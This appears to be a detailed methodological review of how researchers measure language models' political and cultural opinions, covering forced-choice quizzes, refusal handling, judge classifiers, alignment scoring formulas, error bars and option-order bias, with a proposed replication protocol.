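Criticism of forced choice began with *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The four options run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option, and the answers place a person on two scales, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. The researchers found 12 earlier papers that had given the quiz to language models. Ten had used prompts designed to make the model pick an option, and none had conclusively shown that its results would hold if the wording changed.

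The researchers first gave ten models the statements and options without telling them to choose one. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the fourth GPT model gave one only once. The Llama 2 models gave valid answers 6.5% to 45.2% of the time, and the two Mistral models 71.0% and 75.8%. Two of the researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. About 95% included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, 63% gave arguments for both sides, and 22% for only one. Only 6% were refusals to answer.

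The researchers next tried to make the models choose an answer with four increasingly forceful prompts, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Both GPT-4 models still gave almost no valid answers. The GPT-3.5 models gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time, and one Mistral model always did. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompts included threats. A forced-choice ranking therefore either leaves out models that don't give valid answers or compares models that needed different amounts of pressure.

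For the last two experiments, the researchers kept GPT-3.5 and the older Mistral model, which had complied most. They reworded the opening question in ten ways that a person would hardly notice. Both models stayed on the libertarian left, but their positions shifted a lot. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social scale when asked how it "perceives" the statements, and −3.2 and −4.4 when told to state its opinion. Each model's two most distant positions were further apart than the quiz's placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Depending on the wording, GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14.

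Finally, they asked for free text, such as a blog post giving an opinion on the statement. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the quiz format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement. Most of the changes moved the models' answers to the right on economics and towards the libertarian end on social questions.

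There is strong evidence that the format changed the models' answers, but weaker evidence that it shifted their ideology. Every reversal went from agreement in the quiz to disagreement in free text, so the models may just have a general tendency to agree in the quiz format. The political direction of the shift would then depend on how the statements were worded. Including statements worded the opposite way would have revealed this tendency. The free-text prompts were more natural than the quiz, but they still pushed the models to answer by telling them to take a clear stance.

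Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models on tasks that resemble their real use, varying the prompts extensively, and making only local claims. For example, a study could report that a model's blog posts usually described easy access to guns as contributing to violence, but not that the model supports gun control.

### What forcing hides in newer models

Current models pick a side more readily than GPT-4 did in early 2024. Pradhan and colleagues made each model choose a side six times per question, alternating the order of the two sides. The choices split evenly in only 13 of the 1,320 combinations of model and question. But forced choices still differ from ordinary answers. When giving policy advice, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B seldom reached a verdict, while the other four models reached one at least three quarters of the time.

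*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap within the multiple-choice format. It asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, mattered more, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of the answers were neutral, whereas a forced choice would have recorded a preference every time.

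When the researchers discarded the neutral answers to these abstract comparisons, the ranking of values from the remaining answers predicted forced choices in concrete dilemmas much better. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But when they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero for many models, because few decisive choices were left for ranking the values. To learn both whether a model has a preference and which way it leans, a tester needs to ask with and without the neutral options.

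A tester also cannot correct old forced-choice results by a fixed amount. *GYROval* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons and finds that they disagree even on the direction of the effect. Some report weaker cultural patterns under forced choice, others report nearly random answers after adjusting for option order, and one reports broadly consistent results across formats.

### Counting refusals

Suppose a model is asked the gun question 100 times. It blames easy access in 30 replies, plays it down in 10 and refuses in 60. A tester who drops the refusals will report that 75% of the model's answers blame easy access, though only 30% of all its replies did. Reporting all three counts avoids this problem. If the missing answers matter to the conclusion, the tester can also give a range, from 30% if none of them would have blamed easy access to 90% if all of them would have.

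Refusal rates vary with the prompt as well as the model. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked recent models Swiss referendum questions and found that Gemini refused 98% of the brief German versions but 13% of those with full context. Mistral refused 42% of the brief questions in Romansh, which inflated its share of "yes" votes in that language. On a separate voting questionnaire, the study excluded four models that refused more than a quarter of the questions, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the most at 83.6%.

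Dropping the questions that models refuse, instead of dropping the models, can remove divisive questions from a survey. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) leaves out of its main analysis any question that at least one model refused completely. The dropped questions included one asking people to place themselves between left and right, and one asking how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. Human respondents also skipped these two more than any others, so the remaining questions are probably less divisive than the original survey.

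Missing answers in the human data need the same care. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) first excludes people who gave no answer, then includes them as a separate category and finds that its conclusions hold. A model's refusals can also be a result. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports them separately from stance and tests whether a model refuses more often when the user states a particular political identity.

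A refusal is also different from a balanced reply. In Röttger and colleagues' sample, most of the answers that didn't fit the quiz's options discussed the issue at length. Recording them as refusals would have made the models look evasive, even though many of the answers explained both sides.

### When a classifier reads the answers

Free text avoids most of these problems, but somebody has to decide what each reply means, and the mistakes feed into the result. Let *p* be the true share of replies that agree with a statement, *s* the chance that the classifier recognises agreement, and *f* the chance that it sees agreement where there is none. The tester will then observe:

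observed share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose 10% of replies agree, and the classifier correctly labels 90% of the replies that agree and 90% of those that don't. It will then label 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, of all replies as agreeing, which is nearly double the true share. A tester who knows both error rates can recover the true share: (0.18 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.1. The tester has to measure these rates on replies from the model under test, because a classifier that is accurate on one model's blunt replies may misclassify another's hedged ones.

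Labelled examples make a model much better at sorting replies into a poll's options. Wang and colleagues found that an ordinary model was right 35% of the time, and that four examples in the prompt raised this to 72%. Training on 80 labelled replies raised it to 96%, and training on 1,000 raised it to 99%.

Röttger and colleagues checked their classifier against 200 replies that people had labelled, and it was right on at least 99% for each model. But only ten of the 200 were neither agreement nor disagreement, so the check is weak evidence of how well the classifier would handle a model that usually declines to take a side.

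Many recent studies use two models as judges. Pradhan and colleagues had two models score each reply from −4 to +4 without being told which model wrote it, and 97.7% of the paired scores were within a point of each other. Such agreement rules out much random error, but both judges can make the same mistake, which only human labels will reveal. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* excludes answers that the judges label differently and also shows the results for each judge alone. The separate results are important because disputed answers, like refusals, are unlikely to be typical, so excluding them could bias the findings.

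When two models score similarly, the choice of judge can also determine which ranks higher. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) used four models as judges to score how even other models' tone is when they treat political opposites. GPT-5.5 received 26.8% from one judge and 41.7% from another. The study's own tuned model ranked first with all four judges, but the order of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 depended on the judge.

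### Reasoning before answering

Libovický tested how much such choices affect a comparison with the World Values Survey. He gave four small models 143 questions and asked for either only a number or a step-by-step justification followed by the number. He also compared always taking the most probable next token with drawing tokens at random, as chatbots normally do. The table gives the average squared difference between the models' and Americans' answers, with every scale converted to run from 0 to 1. For comparison, the United States and Britain differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069.

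| Model | Number only, most probable | Number only, random draws | Reasoning first, most probable | Reasoning first, random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

Depending on the method used to get its answers, Mistral is either about as close to Americans as people in another Western country are, or much further from them than Germans are from Iranians. Drawing answers at random brought every model closer to Americans. Having the models reason first and then drawing answers at random brought three models closer but doubled EuroLLM's distance.

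Libovický recommends having the model reason before it answers and sampling at least 100 answers per question, where most earlier studies had sampled between one and ten. The advice on sampling is sound, since his averages only settled at around 100 answers. The case for reasoning first is weaker. He reasonably argues that it resembles how people use chatbots, but a closer match with Americans' answers doesn't make a method more accurate unless the model is supposed to resemble Americans.

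His other innovation was to ask the whole questionnaire in one conversation and treat each conversation as one respondent. He could then check whether answers correlate as they do in people, for example whether respondents who want a larger role for religion also hold traditional views on motherhood. He measured how far the correlations between all pairs of questions differed from those among Americans. Between countries, this distance ranges from 0.64 to 0.95. Mistral scored 1.62 in the set-up that best matched Americans' average answers, because its answers were too strongly correlated.

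Some of that neatness may come from asking all the questions in a single conversation, where earlier answers can influence later ones. Asking each question in a fresh conversation removes this influence, but then the answers can't be linked to one another. Fresh conversations are therefore better for measuring separate opinions, but simulating respondents requires a single conversation.

Ahnert and colleagues found no consistent benefit from reasoning, much as IBM's researchers had with their opinion survey. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four small models explained themselves before choosing between two options. The tendency to favor an option because of its position grew sharply in three of them and reversed direction in the fourth.

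Answers without reasoning are also becoming difficult to obtain. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to show no working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. Users can no longer switch off reasoning in flagship commercial models. Researchers who report "direct answers" should say how they obtained them.

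### Preferences with nothing at stake

*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of wording on choices where no political or moral view could interfere. Five models chose between pairs of numbers, baby names and invented cities. Each pair appeared in both orders and with 50 near-identical questions, which gave 20,000 choices per model for each kind of item.

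The models picked the larger number 70% to 79% of the time and mostly favoured names that begin with a vowel. They also had a weaker preference for soft sounds, as in "bouba", which the paper's title refers to. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the name listed first in 82% of cases, and GPT-5 Mini in 51%. If each pair had been shown in only one order, much of Haiku's habit would have looked like a preference between names.

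Rewording the question strengthened, weakened or reversed these preferences. "Which one would you put first?" made Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the name that comes first in the alphabet, which is an understandable reading of the question. "Please identify your preferred option" also produced unusual results, which the researchers could not explain. In all 21 patterns they examined, answers varied across the 50 wordings more than chance would explain.

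Wording probably matters less on questions where tuning has given a model a firm position, but a tester rarely knows in advance which questions those are. Using several wordings shows whether a model's answer about guns stays the same or changes as it might on a question where no settled view is needed, such as whether 412 is nicer than 385.

### A protocol another team could repeat

The following plan measures one model's default answers to 50 policy questions.

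1. **Fix the set-up.** Record the model's dated version, the system prompt, the temperature (which controls how random the draws are) and the reasoning setting. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) recommends dated versions because a provider can update a model without notice.
2. **Write the prompts before seeing any answers.** Prepare five wordings of each question and have two people confirm that they mean the same. Put every option in words. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), labelling the ends of a scale moved the differences between simulated political groups towards the human pattern in all six comparisons.
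3. **Force a choice.** Use each wording with the options in the original and reversed order, and draw ten answers for each, always in a new conversation. That makes 100 answers per question, with a standard error of about five percentage points when the model is evenly split.
4. **Repeat step 3 with a way out.** Add "it depends" and "no opinion" to the options.
5. **Ask for free text.** Turn each question into five requests that a user might make, such as help with thinking through a local gun law, and draw 20 replies to each. Don't tell the model to take a side.
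6. **Classify the replies.** Use separate labels for each position, a balanced answer, a refusal and an unusable reply. Have two models from different developers label everything, and two people label a random 200 replies plus at least 50 that the models marked as balanced or refused. Weight the extra replies down when estimating error rates.
7. **Report every reply.** Give the share for each label out of all 100 answers, then the split among those that took a position. Show the range across wordings and option orders, and the results for each judge alone.
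8. **Add other methods only if the claim needs them.** Ask for percentages or a group's answer to test what the model has learned about people. When reading letter probabilities, list the questions on which the options together hold less than one half.
9. **Publish the prompts, raw replies and labels,** so that another team can classify the same text differently.

Steps 3 to 5 produce 15,000 answers.

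## Scoring the answers

After collecting a model's answers to Pew's question about guns, a tester has two opinion distributions, one from the model and one from the public. The tester then expresses the difference between them as a number.

### When the options run in order

For ordered options, Santurkar and colleagues use the *1-Wasserstein distance*. Number the options from 1 to N and picture each distribution as piles of sand standing on those numbers. The distance is the least work that turns one set of piles into the other, where work means the amount of sand times the number of steps it travels. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, give a shortcut, which is to add up the gaps between the running totals:

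W(P, H) = Σ |F_P(i) − F_H(i)|

F_P(i) is the share of the model's answers that fall on option i or an earlier one, and F_H(i) is the same share for people. The largest possible distance is N − 1, when everyone is at one end and the model is at the other. OpinionQA's alignment score divides by that maximum, subtracts the result from 1 and averages over the questions in a set Q:

A = (1/|Q|) Σ [1 − W(q) / (N − 1)]

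Here is the calculation for one question with invented numbers.

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Model | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| People, running total | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Model, running total | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gap | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 0.99, so the score is 1 − 0.99/3 = 0.67.

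Santurkar and colleagues chose this measure because many others ignore the order of the options. If every person answered "a great deal", a model that always gave the answer "a fair amount" would score 0.67, and one that always gave the answer "not at all" would score 0. A measure that only checks whether the same options received the same shares would treat the two models as equally wrong. Their measure, however, assumes that all steps are the same size, so moving from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" counts as much as moving from "not too much" to "not at all".

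Some options have no natural place in the order. Santurkar and colleagues give a final "neither" option the average of the other options' numbers. They leave refusals out of the alignment score and compare them separately. The four base models they tested put between 13% and 21% of their probability on refusing, compared with 1.5% for Pew's respondents, and this difference doesn't affect the score.

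### Floors and ceilings

A guess that puts 0.25 on every option scores higher than the model's 0.67, even though the model correctly names the most common answer and the guess uses no knowledge of guns or Americans. The guess's running totals are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, the gaps are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.15, and the score is 1 − 0.50/3 = 0.83.

The confident model scores lower than the even guess because it puts everything on the most common answer, which 60% of these people didn't choose. Matching the public's answers would mean moving the model's answers almost one step on average, but the even guess only half a step. The best single answer under this formula, "a fair amount", would do little better, scoring 0.73. The result reverses when most people agree. If 90% had said "a great deal" and 10% "a fair amount", the confident model would score 0.97 and the even guess 0.53.

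This is why Santurkar and colleagues also compared text-davinci-003 with sharpened versions of each group's answers. Sharpening the public's answers in the table puts practically everyone on "a great deal" and raises the model's score from 0.67 to 0.997. The model's answers match the public's most popular choice but understate how many people reject it, and a single alignment score can't separate those two facts.

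A reader therefore needs to know the *floor*, which is the score an uninformed guess would have received. "Random guessing" is too vague a description of it. On the question above, spreading the probability evenly scores 0.83, but putting it all on one randomly chosen option scores 0.58 on average. Santurkar and colleagues describe their random baseline as a model that picks one option per question, which is much easier to beat than an even spread.

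The *ceiling* is below 1 because the human figures are themselves estimates from a sample. Suh and colleagues estimate it by resampling the respondents, as Mao and colleagues did. With both bounds, a tester can work out how much of the possible range a model covers:

share of the range = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

On MindVote, the set of social media polls, the best model scored 0.892. The floor was 0.701 and the ceiling was 0.972, so the model covered 0.191 of the 0.271 between them, or about 70%. Llama 2 13B's score of 0.807 looks only slightly worse, but it covers 39% of that range.

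Suh and colleagues asked models to predict the answers of 22 American groups to OpinionQA's 500 contentious questions. They report distances, so lower scores are better and the even guess is their "upper bound", whereas Mao and colleagues call it the lower bound. The last column below shows the result of applying the same formula to Suh and colleagues' figures.

| | Average distance | Share of the range |
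|---|---|---|
| Resampled people | 0.031 | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 27% |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.173 | 3% |
| Even guess | 0.178 | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B, chat version | 0.308 | −88% |

The chat version did so badly because it put a high probability on one letter, often A. The scores of 0.308 and 0.173 show that one model did better than the other, but only the comparison with the even guess in the table shows that the better model had learned almost nothing this test could detect.

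Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, build the floor into the score. They use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, and compare the model's distance from people with the even guess's distance from people:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, even guess))

An even guess scores 0 and a perfect match scores 100. In the gun example, the confident model's distance from the human answers is 0.59 and the even guess's is 0.20, so the model scores −195. The formula would divide by zero when people split evenly, so Hu and colleagues divide by the even guess's average distance across the whole dataset instead. Of the 45 models they tested on 20 datasets, ten scored below 0 and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. They don't adjust the top of the scale for sampling error, but they chose datasets with many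 participants, so this probably lowers the models' scores only slightly.

### Representativeness, steerability and topic consistency

Representativeness is the alignment score between a model's opinions and those of a chosen set of people. Santurkar and colleagues write it as R = A(D_m, D_O, Q), where D_m is the model's default opinion distribution and D_O is that of all respondents. Replacing D_O with D_G, the distribution for one group, gives the model's representativeness for that group.

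For steerability they score the model again after a prompt has named the group. That result is a level, and a model can reach a high level without moving if it was close to the group already. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends subtracting, which gives the improvement:

gain = distance before steering − distance after steering

Suppose that a group splits 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25 on the gun question, and that the model's default is 0.48, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.04. The distance is 0.94, for a score of 0.69. When told to answer as a member of the group, the model gives 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50. The distance falls to 0.55, a gain of 0.39, and the score rises to 0.82. But the model has overshot, putting half its probability on "not at all", which only a quarter of the group chose. Because a model can show a positive gain while exaggerating a group's views, the survey also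 advises testing questions on which the groups barely differ. On those questions, a model that invents a difference will move away from the group.

Santurkar and colleagues keep the best of three prompts for each question, which can raise the average score. If one prompt scores 0.9 and 0.6 on two questions and another scores 0.6 and 0.9, each averages 0.75, but taking the higher score on each question gives an average of 0.90. Nobody using the model could choose prompts this way without already knowing the group's answers.

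Their *topic consistency* measures whether a model is closest to the same group on every topic. The tester finds the group with the highest representativeness averaged over all topics, then counts the share of topics on which that group also comes first:

C = (number of topics with the same closest group) / (number of topics)

A model that is closest to liberals overall, and on 14 of 23 topics, scores 14/23 = 0.61. The nine models' scores, averaged over traits such as religion, income and ideology, ranged from 0.39 to 0.62. These scores are hard to interpret because they depend only on which group is closest on each topic, not on how much closer it is. Across all questions, text-davinci-002 scored 0.767 for closeness to liberals and 0.763 for closeness to moderates. When gaps are that small, a few questions can change which group is closest on a topic. The score expected by chance also differs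 by trait, since a random pick would match one time in five for the five ideology groups and one time in 12 for the 12 religious groups.

### When the options have no order

GlobalOpinionQA asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, not a moral issue, or dependent on the situation. Numbering these options from 1 to 4 would make "not a moral issue" a neighbour of "morally unacceptable" for no good reason, and listing them differently would change the Wasserstein distance. Durmus and colleagues use the *Jensen-Shannon distance*, which ignores the order. It compares each distribution with M, the average of the two:

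JS = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ H log(H/M)

distance = √JS

The similarity score is 1 minus the distance. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0, when the two distributions share no options, to 1, when they are identical. Unlike some related measures, it stays finite when a model gives an option no probability.

The score depends heavily on the details of the formula. In the gun example, the model and the public score 0.39 with base-2 logarithms and 0.50 with natural logarithms. A tester who forgets the square root and subtracts the base-2 divergence from 1 gets 0.63. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* therefore recommends that researchers state which quantity and which base they used. Readers shouldn't compare a Jensen-Shannon score from one study with a Wasserstein score from another.

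Many questions in GlobalOpinionQA have ordered options, such as "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", while others do not. The Jensen-Shannon distance ignores this order, which is useful information. Durmus and colleagues say that their method works with any similarity measure, so a tester could separate out the ordered questions and use the Wasserstein distance for them. The two sets would then need separate averages.

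### Agreement with a forum verdict

The simplest score for Reddit's moral dilemmas is raw agreement, the share of posts on which the model gives the forum's verdict. Suppose a forum clears 800 of 1,000 posters and blames 200. Model A clears everyone, so it agrees with the forum on the 800 cleared posters. Model B blames 200 posters, of whom the forum blamed 100, so Model B agrees with the forum on 700 cleared posters and 100 blamed ones. Both models have a raw agreement of 80%, although Model A's verdicts don't depend on what the posts say.

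*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each judge kept its own proportions of verdicts but assigned them at random. For Model A, p_e = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80, so kappa is 0. For Model B, p_e = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.12/0.32 = 0.375.

Kappa uses the floor-and-ceiling formula again, with chance agreement as the floor and perfect agreement as the ceiling. That ceiling is high, since the forum's own readers disagree with one another. Kappa differs slightly from Krippendorff's alpha, which Sachdeva and van Nuenen used. Alpha pools the two judges' verdicts before working out chance agreement, so Model A has an alpha of −0.11 but a kappa of 0.

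Ordinary kappa gives every disagreement among the forum's five labels the same weight, so blaming both parties instead of neither counts the same as blaming the wrong one. If a tester knows what share of readers chose each label, they don't need to choose a single verdict and can use the Jensen-Shannon distance, as with any other unordered options.

### Coverage of a discussion

Mundada and colleagues score a model by the viewpoints in a thread that its answer mentions. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* pairs coverage with a second figure, *validity*, which is the share of the model's own points that people support:

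coverage = matched viewpoints / viewpoints in the thread

validity = matched viewpoints / viewpoints in the answer

In the earlier example, an answer mentioned five of the eight viewpoints in the dinner thread, for a coverage of 62.5%. If it made ten distinct points, its validity is 5/10, or 50%. A shorter answer with four distinct points, all matching viewpoints in the thread, has a coverage of 50% and a validity of 100%. The longer answer scores higher on coverage, and would do so even if its other five points were nonsense. Validity can also mislead when the reference is a single thread, because a sensible point that no commenter made lowers the answer's score.

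The counts also depend on how finely the method divides opinions. If it split one of the matched viewpoints into two, and the answer mentioned both, coverage would rise to 6/9, or 67%, even though the answer was the same. Mistakes by the model that checks for matches also change coverage. If it wrongly credited the answer with one in five of the missing viewpoints, the expected coverage would be (5 + 3 × 0.2)/8, or 70%.

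A reviewer of Mundada and colleagues' work objected that coverage gives an opinion from a few comments the same weight as a popular one. Mundada and colleagues replied that they were following the usual convention for Overton pluralism, which is defensible if the aim is to show users views they might not have considered. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report the alternative, a score that weights each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it. On their gun control question, about 61% of participants held one of the six viewpoints and about 5% held another. A reply covering only those two would score 2/6, or 0.33, without weights and about 0.66 with them.

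Coverage scores also need a low baseline for comparison. In the same study, replies that satisfied exactly one group on every question would have averaged 0.169 without weights, and the eight models scored only a little more than twice that.

### Error bars

A score averaged over 100 questions would be different with another 100 questions on the same subjects. If the scores for single questions have a standard deviation s, the average over n questions has a standard error of s/√n. With s = 0.15 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.015, and a 95% interval extends about 0.03 on either side of the average. This formula assumes that the questions are independent, but questions from one Pew list are more alike than questions from different polls, so the true uncertainty is usually larger.

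Poole-Dayan and colleagues find the confidence interval with a *bootstrap*, which doesn't require a formula for the standard error. They draw 60 questions at random from their 60, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average. They do this many times and use the middle 95% of these averages as the interval.

When two models answer the same questions, it is better to subtract their scores question by question than to compare their separate intervals, which ignore that a question that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. Suppose two models average 0.80 and 0.78 on 100 questions, each with the standard deviation above. If we treat their scores as unrelated, the difference of 0.02 has a standard error of 0.021 and could easily be due to chance. If we instead subtract the scores on each question and the differences have a standard deviation of only 0.05, the standard error is 0.005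 and the lead is clear. Poole-Dayan and colleagues make a similar adjustment for how hard each question is.

Repeated runs deal with another source of error, the random draws behind each answer. If each run adds noise with a standard deviation r to a question's score, and the tester averages k runs, then:

standard error = √(s²/n + r²/(n × k))

With r = 0.10, one run of 100 questions gives a standard error of 0.018. Ten runs reduce it only to 0.015, while a single run of 200 questions gives 0.013. More runs can't make up for too few questions if the claim is about gun policy in general. If the claim is only about these 100 questions, the first term disappears, and ten runs cut the standard error from 0.010 to 0.003.

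Too few draws also lower the score itself, and error bars don't show this. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question and the model's probabilities match them exactly. With one draw, the model appears to be entirely on one side, and the alignment score averages 0.52. It averages 0.88 with ten draws and 0.96 with 100. Sampling one answer per question therefore makes a perfectly representative model look unrepresentative, and lowers its score more than that of a model that always gives the same answer.

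The human figures have the same problem in small groups. One of the Pew polls in OpinionQA had 2,596 respondents, of whom about 0.9%, or roughly 23 people, were Hindu. If half of them chose an option, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from roughly 30% to 70%. A model's measured distance from Hindu Americans could therefore be mostly sampling noise in the poll.

### What an average can hide

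Averages can also hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose a model gives the liberal answer 20 points more often than the public does on guns and 20 points less often on religion. Its average lean is zero, so that figure alone would make it look like a perfect centrist. The alignment score avoids this cancellation because distances are never negative. But it doesn't record the direction of an error, so a model that leaned left on both topics could get the same score. A table with the signed difference for each topic would show how the two models differ.

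Errors can cancel between groups even when the tester uses distances. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives the example of two equally large groups, in which 80% and 20% of people prefer option A. A model that reverses the groups predicts 20% and 80%, so it is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group, but its prediction of 50% for the whole population is correct.

Even on a single question, the alignment score can be high when the model leaves out a small minority's view. In another of the survey's examples, people split 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 over three options, and the model gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If the options are ordered, the score is 0.95, although the model never gives the answer that 10% of people chose. Listing the options that people chose but the model almost never gives would reveal these omissions.

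Rankings can also change from topic to topic. On MindVote, o3-medium scores higher than DeepSeek-R1 overall (0.892 to 0.876) and on social issues (0.925 to 0.892), but DeepSeek-R1 scores higher on technology (0.889 to 0.868). Mao and colleagues' table of topic scores doesn't include the score an even guess would get on each topic, so we can't tell from it whether o3-medium understands opinion on social issues better than opinion on technology. Its score may be higher on social issues because an even guess comes closer to the votes on that topic.

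## Testing whether a score is stable and means what it claims

A score is *reliable* if repeating the measurement gives roughly the same result, and *valid* if it measures what the tester says it does. A reliable score can still be invalid. A model that always picks option A will get the same score each time the test is repeated, and if A is the liberal answer to most of the questions, the model will look liberal, though the score reflects only its habit of picking A. An unreliable score is no use either, because a score that changes when the tester reverses the options can't represent a political view. Röttger and colleagues raised this doubt about one political quiz, and other researchers have since run similar tests on much larger sets of questions.

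### The pull of the letter A

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, examined the method behind OpinionQA, which reads a model's probabilities for the option letters. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks about such things as sex, health insurance and income. They then shuffled the answers while keeping the letters in alphabetical order, and averaged the results. A model that ignored the order would choose the letter A equally often as any other, so they defined its bias on a question with k options as:

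A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

Suppose a model picks A 80% of the time when asked a respondent's sex, whichever answer is listed first. Its bias toward A is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. The model seems to describe a population that is 80% male when "male" is listed first and 80% female when "female" is listed first. All 43 models had a substantial bias of this kind. The bias was strongest in the small models and about as strong in tuned models as in base models.

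Averaging over both orders removes the bias, but in this example it leaves an even split, which doesn't indicate an opinion either. In the experiment, the base models' corrected answers were likewise close to evenly split on every question, even on whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. The tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions.

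A model has no sex or health insurance, so these questions may be a poor test of its opinions. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a related pattern on the questions in OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. The more evenly a group's answers were spread, the better the models seemed to represent it. To see why, suppose a model splits 50 to 50 on a yes-or-no question. Its alignment score is 0.95 with a group that splits 55 to 45 and 0.70 with one that splits 80 to 20. If the first group instead split 45 to 55, the score would still be 0.95, so we can't tell from the score which side the model is on.

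This casts doubt on part of what Santurkar and colleagues found. The groups closest to the base models in their study, such as moderates and people on low incomes, have the most evenly spread answers in their categories, while widowed people and people over 65 have the least evenly spread. The base models may therefore match older people poorly because older people's answers are less evenly spread, rather than because the training data lacks their writing. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that order bias could also explain the shift towards liberal and wealthy Americans after tuning. That is more speculative, since a preference for certain letters would favour liberals only if liberal answers tended to have those letters.

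*GYROval*, a 2026 benchmark of cultural values, reviews remedies for the bias caused by the order and lettering of answer options. Telling a model that the options are in random order doesn't remove the bias. Removing the letters reduces it, but also lowers accuracy on tests that have right answers. The most dependable remedy for commercial models is to present the options in different orders, which means asking a two-option question twice. With more options, a tester can rotate them so that each appears once in every position, instead of trying every possible order. Varying the order is also a better use of money than repeating the question in the same order. In an experiment that *GYROval* cites, alternating the order raised agreement from 60.9% to 62.5% for GPT-4 and from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT, compared with same-order repeats at the same cost.

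An average of 50 to 50 can come from a model whose answers are split in both orders of the options or from one that always picks the option listed first. A tester should therefore also report the *flip rate*, the share of questions on which the answer changes when only the wording or format changes.

### Changes that affect models but not people

Wording affects people's answers too. Respondents tend to agree with statements they are shown, and in written surveys they favour options near the top of the list. If models had the same habits, testers could rely on what pollsters already know about those habits. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) checked whether they do in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, using 2,578 pairs of questions based on Pew's polls. In some pairs, the second version had a change known to sway people in a particular direction. In the others, it had typos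 or scrambled letters, which don't affect people's answers. The researchers drew 50 answers to each version from nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation.

None of the nine models matched the human pattern on all five biases, and all of them changed their answers in response to typos or scrambled letters. Models tuned on human ratings were less affected than their base versions by the changes that sway people, but usually more affected by the spelling errors.

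Some of the pairs differ in meaning as well as wording. One original question asks whether voting is a privilege that can be limited, while its altered version asks whether voting is a fundamental right that should not be forbidden. Different answers to these may reflect the change in meaning rather than instability in the model's answers. The results with spelling errors are better evidence of instability because the errors leave the meaning intact. They show that a question Pew has tested carefully on people still needs testing on a model.

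### Stability, extrapolation and steering

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind claims that a model shares a country's culture: that the result is stable, that it extends to other issues, and that a prompt can steer the model to a chosen culture. The paper tested them on five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

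One test of stability varied the format of 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA by reversing the order of the options and by asking for either the number of an option or its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between 15 countries was 0.114, and the changes in format often moved a model's answers by more than that.

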